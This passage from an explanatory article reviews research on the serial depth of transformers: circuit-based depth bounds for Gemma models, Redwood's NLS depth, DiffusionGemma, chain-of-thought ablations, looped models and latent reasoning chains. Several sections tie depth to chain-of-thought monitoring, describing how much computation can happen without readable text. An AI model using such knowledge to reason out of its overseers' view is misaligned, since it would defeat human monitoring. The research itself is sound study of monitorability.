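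Even then, they couldn't tell what many of the features meant until they tested them on artificial texts with known line widths. Automatic labeling doesn't solve this. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which looked for similar features in open models, found that some automatically generated descriptions of position-tracking features were wrong.

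## Counting sequential steps and adding more of them

How many steps a network takes in sequence depends on what counts as one step. Goodfellow and colleagues show this with logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes

$$y = \sigma(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If multiplication, addition and $\sigma$ each count as a step, the model has a depth of three. If the whole formula counts as one step, its depth is one. The same program can likewise be longer in one programming language than in another, so Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that a network has no single correct depth.

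One measure of depth in the textbook is the number of operations from input to output, and the other is the number of levels of concepts. The two can differ a lot, as in the earlier example of the face with one eye in shadow. The hierarchy view is mainly about levels of concepts, and the program view is mainly about operations.

### Depth without readable steps

A layer is a crude unit for counting operations, because attention alone involves multiplications, long sums and a division. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses a finer unit from circuit theory. Each step either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number. Adding up $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ steps, rounded up, because a circuit can add many pairs at once.

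A network with one input, two layers of four ReLU units and one output has a depth of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 sequential steps. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights, adds the products in two rounds and applies ReLU, which takes four steps. The output takes three steps, one of multiplication and two of addition.

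Strictly, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is probably intractable for a large network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds on depth.

They define opaque serial depth as the longest computation without an interpretable intermediate step. If the tokens a model writes count as interpretable, its opaque serial depth is that of one forward pass, however much it writes. These are the bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, where $T$ is the length of the text in tokens:

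| Model | Bound | Bound at the maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4{,}370 + 8 \log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $6{,}036 + 10 \log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8{,}482 + 16 \log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to 20 steps.

Opaque serial depth matters to people who monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, because a computation that is too long for one forward pass has to go through the text. The AISI tests of December 2026 and the November study by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, described earlier, suggest that models need that text less as they improve.

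### Redwood's version

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, uses different rules, under which any function of two 32-bit numbers counts as one step. A single step can therefore do several operations at once. The paper's bound for Gemma 3 1B is 73 steps for each of the 22 layers that attend only to nearby tokens and 79 for each of the four that attend to the whole text. The total is 1,922 steps, not counting any outside the layers, compared with 4,490 under the other rules. Depths are comparable only if they were counted under the same rules.

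Sheffield and colleagues also set criteria for an interpretable bottleneck. The model must have learned in pretraining to produce human-understandable output at that point, such as text, code or images. Since pretraining, developers must not have added new kinds of output or modified the model to treat the output as a different kind of data. Training must not send gradients back through the output.

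Developers can apply this standard before they train a model, but text still counts as interpretable even if later training makes it illegible. The measure, called NLS depth, therefore describes a model's design and not whether anyone can follow what the model writes.

For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, a width of $d$ and texts of $S$ tokens, NLS depth is roughly

$$L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$$

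With 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and texts of 131,072 tokens, this gives 6,880. Doubling the width raises it only to 7,200, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 13,760. This is why NLS depth correlates strongly with the number of layers across open models. Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are exceptions, with much more depth per layer. In DeepSeek's case, Sheffield and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in their definition, which fully counts long chains of operations that take very little compute.

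Depth has grown slowly. No open model that writes a chain of thought has an NLS depth above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, a many-fold increase in depth can't be the reason recent models do so much better without written steps, though a smaller increase could have contributed.

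### A model that revises a whole draft

DiffusionGemma shows how much the result can depend on what counts as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) explains that this Google model starts with 256 random tokens and revises them all together, up to 48 times, instead of writing one token at a time. Each revision passes the current tokens to the next, along with a vector for each position. This vector is the average of the possible tokens' vectors, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, the vector is 0.6 times the one for "cat" plus 0.4 times the one for "dog".

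| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, the comparable ordinary model | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the information between revisions is interpretable | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if it isn't | 608,016 |

The last figure is for all 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16. Going by the two DiffusionGemma figures, each revision after the first adds 12,435 steps, so a usual run would take about 160,000 to 210,000 steps.

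To find out whether the vectors are interpretable, Engels and colleagues limited each one to the eight most likely tokens in one test and to tokens with a probability above 3% in another. Neither limit lowered the model's scores on coding, math and science benchmarks. The more likely tokens were mostly predictions of the final token in the same position or a nearby one. Many of the less likely ones were hard to interpret, because when the top token has nearly all the probability, the rest of the top eight are close to arbitrary.

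These results suggest that DiffusionGemma mostly refines a draft, as expected from its design. They don't show that people can follow how it reaches an answer, since every token can change at every revision. Sheffield and colleagues still classify the model as deep because the vectors are a kind of output that pretraining on text didn't provide.

### Writing a partial result down

In the two-hop questions, a partial result could appear too late for the layers that use it. A chain of thought avoids this because each token the model writes enters the next forward pass at layer 1. With 32 layers and 100 written tokens, the longest chain of dependent steps can grow from 32 layers to about 3,200. But only the token returns to layer 1, and it carries about 17 bits, so a longer partial result has to be spread over several tokens.

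He, Fan and colleagues (*Ceiling of a Task*, 2026) tested what the written steps contribute, using the 60 even permutations of five objects, as Merrill and Sabharwal did. Small transformers learned to write the current arrangement after every move and always got the final one right, for sequences of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the written arrangements with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about the 1.67% expected by chance.

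Without a chain of thought, two-layer models could track about 8 moves, four-layer models about 30 and eight-layer models about 110. If each layer handled one move, the limits would be 2, 4 and 8, so these models must combine several moves per layer.

He and colleagues also trained models to write only some of the running arrangements, at regular intervals, but the accuracy of all these models stayed at chance. Four layers can handle up to 30 moves in one pass when training supplies the right arrangement after every move, so the models probably failed because training didn't find a solution, not because they lacked depth.

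They also proved that replacing the chain with anything unrelated to its content limits any transformer to what it can compute in a fixed number of forward passes. Assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ, it can then do no better than chance on long enough sequences of these permutations.

The results for larger models are less clear-cut. When Qwen3-32B had to name an object's orientation after four rotations, it got 62% right with its full chain of thought and at most 3% without one. But without a chain of thought, the Qwen3 models did equally badly on a task that amounts to counting around a circle of 60 places, which doesn't need a long sequence of steps. Their failure on the rotations therefore doesn't show that they had too little depth for the task.

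On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any benchmark, while shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the chain. The steps have to be in order while the model is working out the answer, but once the answer is in the text, the model only has to find the sentence that states it. Cutting the chain short gave a similar result. With only the first half left, Qwen3-32B solved 33% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, another competition, and that half already contained the answer in 38% of cases.

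### What filler can add

Filler tokens can't carry a partial result back to layer 1, because the experimenter chooses them in advance. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) use them to simulate a circuit. Each filler token represents a gate or a wire, and two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer. The first copies values along the wires, and the second combines them at the gates. Adding filler tokens allows more gates in each circuit layer, but adding circuit layers requires more transformer layers.

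The extra width can still matter a great deal. London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The models learned the task with filler but seemed unable to learn it without. London and Kanade also proved that, for a transformer with any given number of layers, adding enough layers makes it possible to compute functions that the original couldn't, even with an amount of filler that grows as a power of the input length.

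### Running the same layers again

A looped model adds depth inside the forward pass by running the same layers more than once. Running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as running 120 layers once, and the developer can add passes without adding weights. Looped models are useful for comparing the program and refinement views because an experimenter can run the same layers again and examine whether they take a new step or refine the last result. Adding a step to an ordinary network requires adding a layer that does something else.

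If each pass takes a new step, a longer problem should need more passes, and the model should fail when it has too few. If each pass instead refines an estimate, the answer should improve gradually, with smaller changes on each pass, and an error introduced along the way should fade.

Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained a model that applies one transformer layer repeatedly to decide whether a route of one-way links leads from one point to another. After training on routes of up to five links, it solved routes of up to eight, but only when it made at least as many passes through the layer as the route had links. With one pass fewer, accuracy dropped to chance.

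Chen's model appears to follow one link per pass because its design lets each point read only from its direct neighbors, so information can't cross more than one link at a time. The model did learn to continue this process beyond the lengths it was trained on. An ordinary transformer with separate layers scored 77% on six links and fell to chance at eight or more.

On two tasks without this restriction, accuracy rose gradually with the number of passes. For chains of five family relationships, it rose from 70% after one pass to 82% after twelve. This is consistent with refinement, but a model that takes several steps per pass and sometimes makes mistakes could produce the same curve.

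Chen also tried rewarding the model for a correct answer after every pass. The accuracy of a wider version of the model on ten-link routes then fell from 84% to about 50%, which is chance. After a single pass, it got 65% right on 12-link questions, although no information could have crossed 12 links by then. It had apparently learned to guess from clues such as how many links a point has. Training a model to give a correct answer after every pass can therefore stop it from learning a method that produces the answer only at the end.

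### Separating the effects of extra passes

Researchers usually test whether a looped model uses its depth by stopping it early and measuring how much worse it gets. Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, argue that this mixes several effects. Their model, Sona, has 16 ordinary layers followed by two blocks, each of which runs four times. A learned marker tells a block which pass it is on. They compared four ways of running the blocks:

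| What runs after the ordinary layers | Loss |
|---|---|
| Only the first pass | 2.643 |
| The first pass, eight times | 1.960 |
| The first block's four passes, then the fourth one four more times | 1.999 |
| All eight passes as trained | 1.217 |

Repeating the first pass accounts for 48% of the 1.425 difference between the first and last rows, and bringing in the second block accounts for 55%. Using four distinct passes of the first block instead of one contributes −3%. The contribution of distinct passes was also close to zero in two other versions of Sona, at 0.5% and −0.1%. The usual test compares the first row with the last, so it would count the whole difference as an effect of depth.

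Dau and colleagues attribute much of the gain from repetition to the output step, which was trained only on vectors that had gone through all eight passes. However, each repeated pass also works on the previous pass's result, so some of the 48% could be real refinement. The experiment shows that this block doesn't need a different operation on each pass, but repeating the same operation may still help.

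They also stress that every version of Sona they tested was undertrained, and that the finding is not a conclusion about looped models in general. They found a very different pattern in Huginn-0125, a public looped model with 3.5 billion weights, whose developers varied the number of passes during training. Its loss fell by 1.83 as the number of passes rose, but barely improved after 16 passes. The size of each update, relative to the vector it changes, shrank from 0.92 to 0.019.

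Dau and colleagues then added random noise to the vector partway through and measured how the noise changed with each pass. In Huginn, it shrank by about 11% per pass, so roughly a third would remain after ten passes. In one version of Sona, it grew by about 7% per pass. It also grew in two ordinary transformers, by 1% per layer in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 6% per layer in Qwen3-1.7B.

One would expect shrinking updates and fading noise if Huginn refines an estimate. The growth in the two Qwen models is some evidence that ordinary layers don't do this, but random noise differs from a mistaken estimate. Layers could correct the mistakes that affect the answer without removing other disturbances.

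Extra passes don't necessarily replace written reasoning. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), the looped Ouro models generated about as many tokens on most tasks with eight passes as with four.

### Chains of vectors

Latent reasoning models combine looping with a chain of thought. They feed the vector from the last layer back in as the next input instead of writing a token. This adds depth, as a written chain does, and a vector can hold far more than a token's 17 bits.

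Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, looked for partial results in such chains. They used CODI, which trains a model to produce a fixed number of vectors, here six, in place of written steps. The task was to start with one number and repeatedly multiply by the next number, add 1, and keep the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the values are 3, 13 and 16, because 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 and 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves a remainder of 16.

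With two or three multiplications, probes and the logit lens could recover every intermediate value. With four or more, they could reliably recover only the last one or two. Even with two multiplications, the computation wasn't spread evenly over the six vectors. Patching in the correct activations restored the answer at the start of the chain and at the first two vectors, but had no effect after that.

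Liang and Pan attribute the missing values to the arithmetic. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible remainders (0, 10, 20, 30 and 40), which discards most of the information from earlier steps. A model can therefore often work out a late value from the last few inputs. With a prime modulus, multiplying by anything except zero loses no information, so this shortcut disappears. The models then became less accurate, and their intermediate values became harder to read or vanished. Fading intermediate values can therefore mean either that the model found a shorter method or that it failed to carry out the long one.

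In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) found a latent chain that did extend to longer problems. They trained five versions of a four-layer transformer to decide which of two points a route leads to, using routes of three to six links. On routes of seven to twelve links, the two latent versions did best. The version that wrote out its steps did worst, although it had done well on the shorter routes. It tended to choose the first step by how many links went into and out of each point, which happened to work in training. Writing out a chain lets a model take more sequential steps, but training may not teach it to take the right ones.

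The clearest evidence of sequential steps came from a latent version that had access only to its six vectors when it answered. Cheng and Zhang swapped two links so that the route led to the other point, then copied a vector from the altered problem into a run on the original. An early vector was enough to change the answer when the swap was near the start of the route, but only later vectors changed it when the swap was further along. The vectors therefore advance the search in order, as expected under the program view. But six vectors can cover twelve links, and the model did about as well with five or seven, so a pass doesn't correspond to one link.
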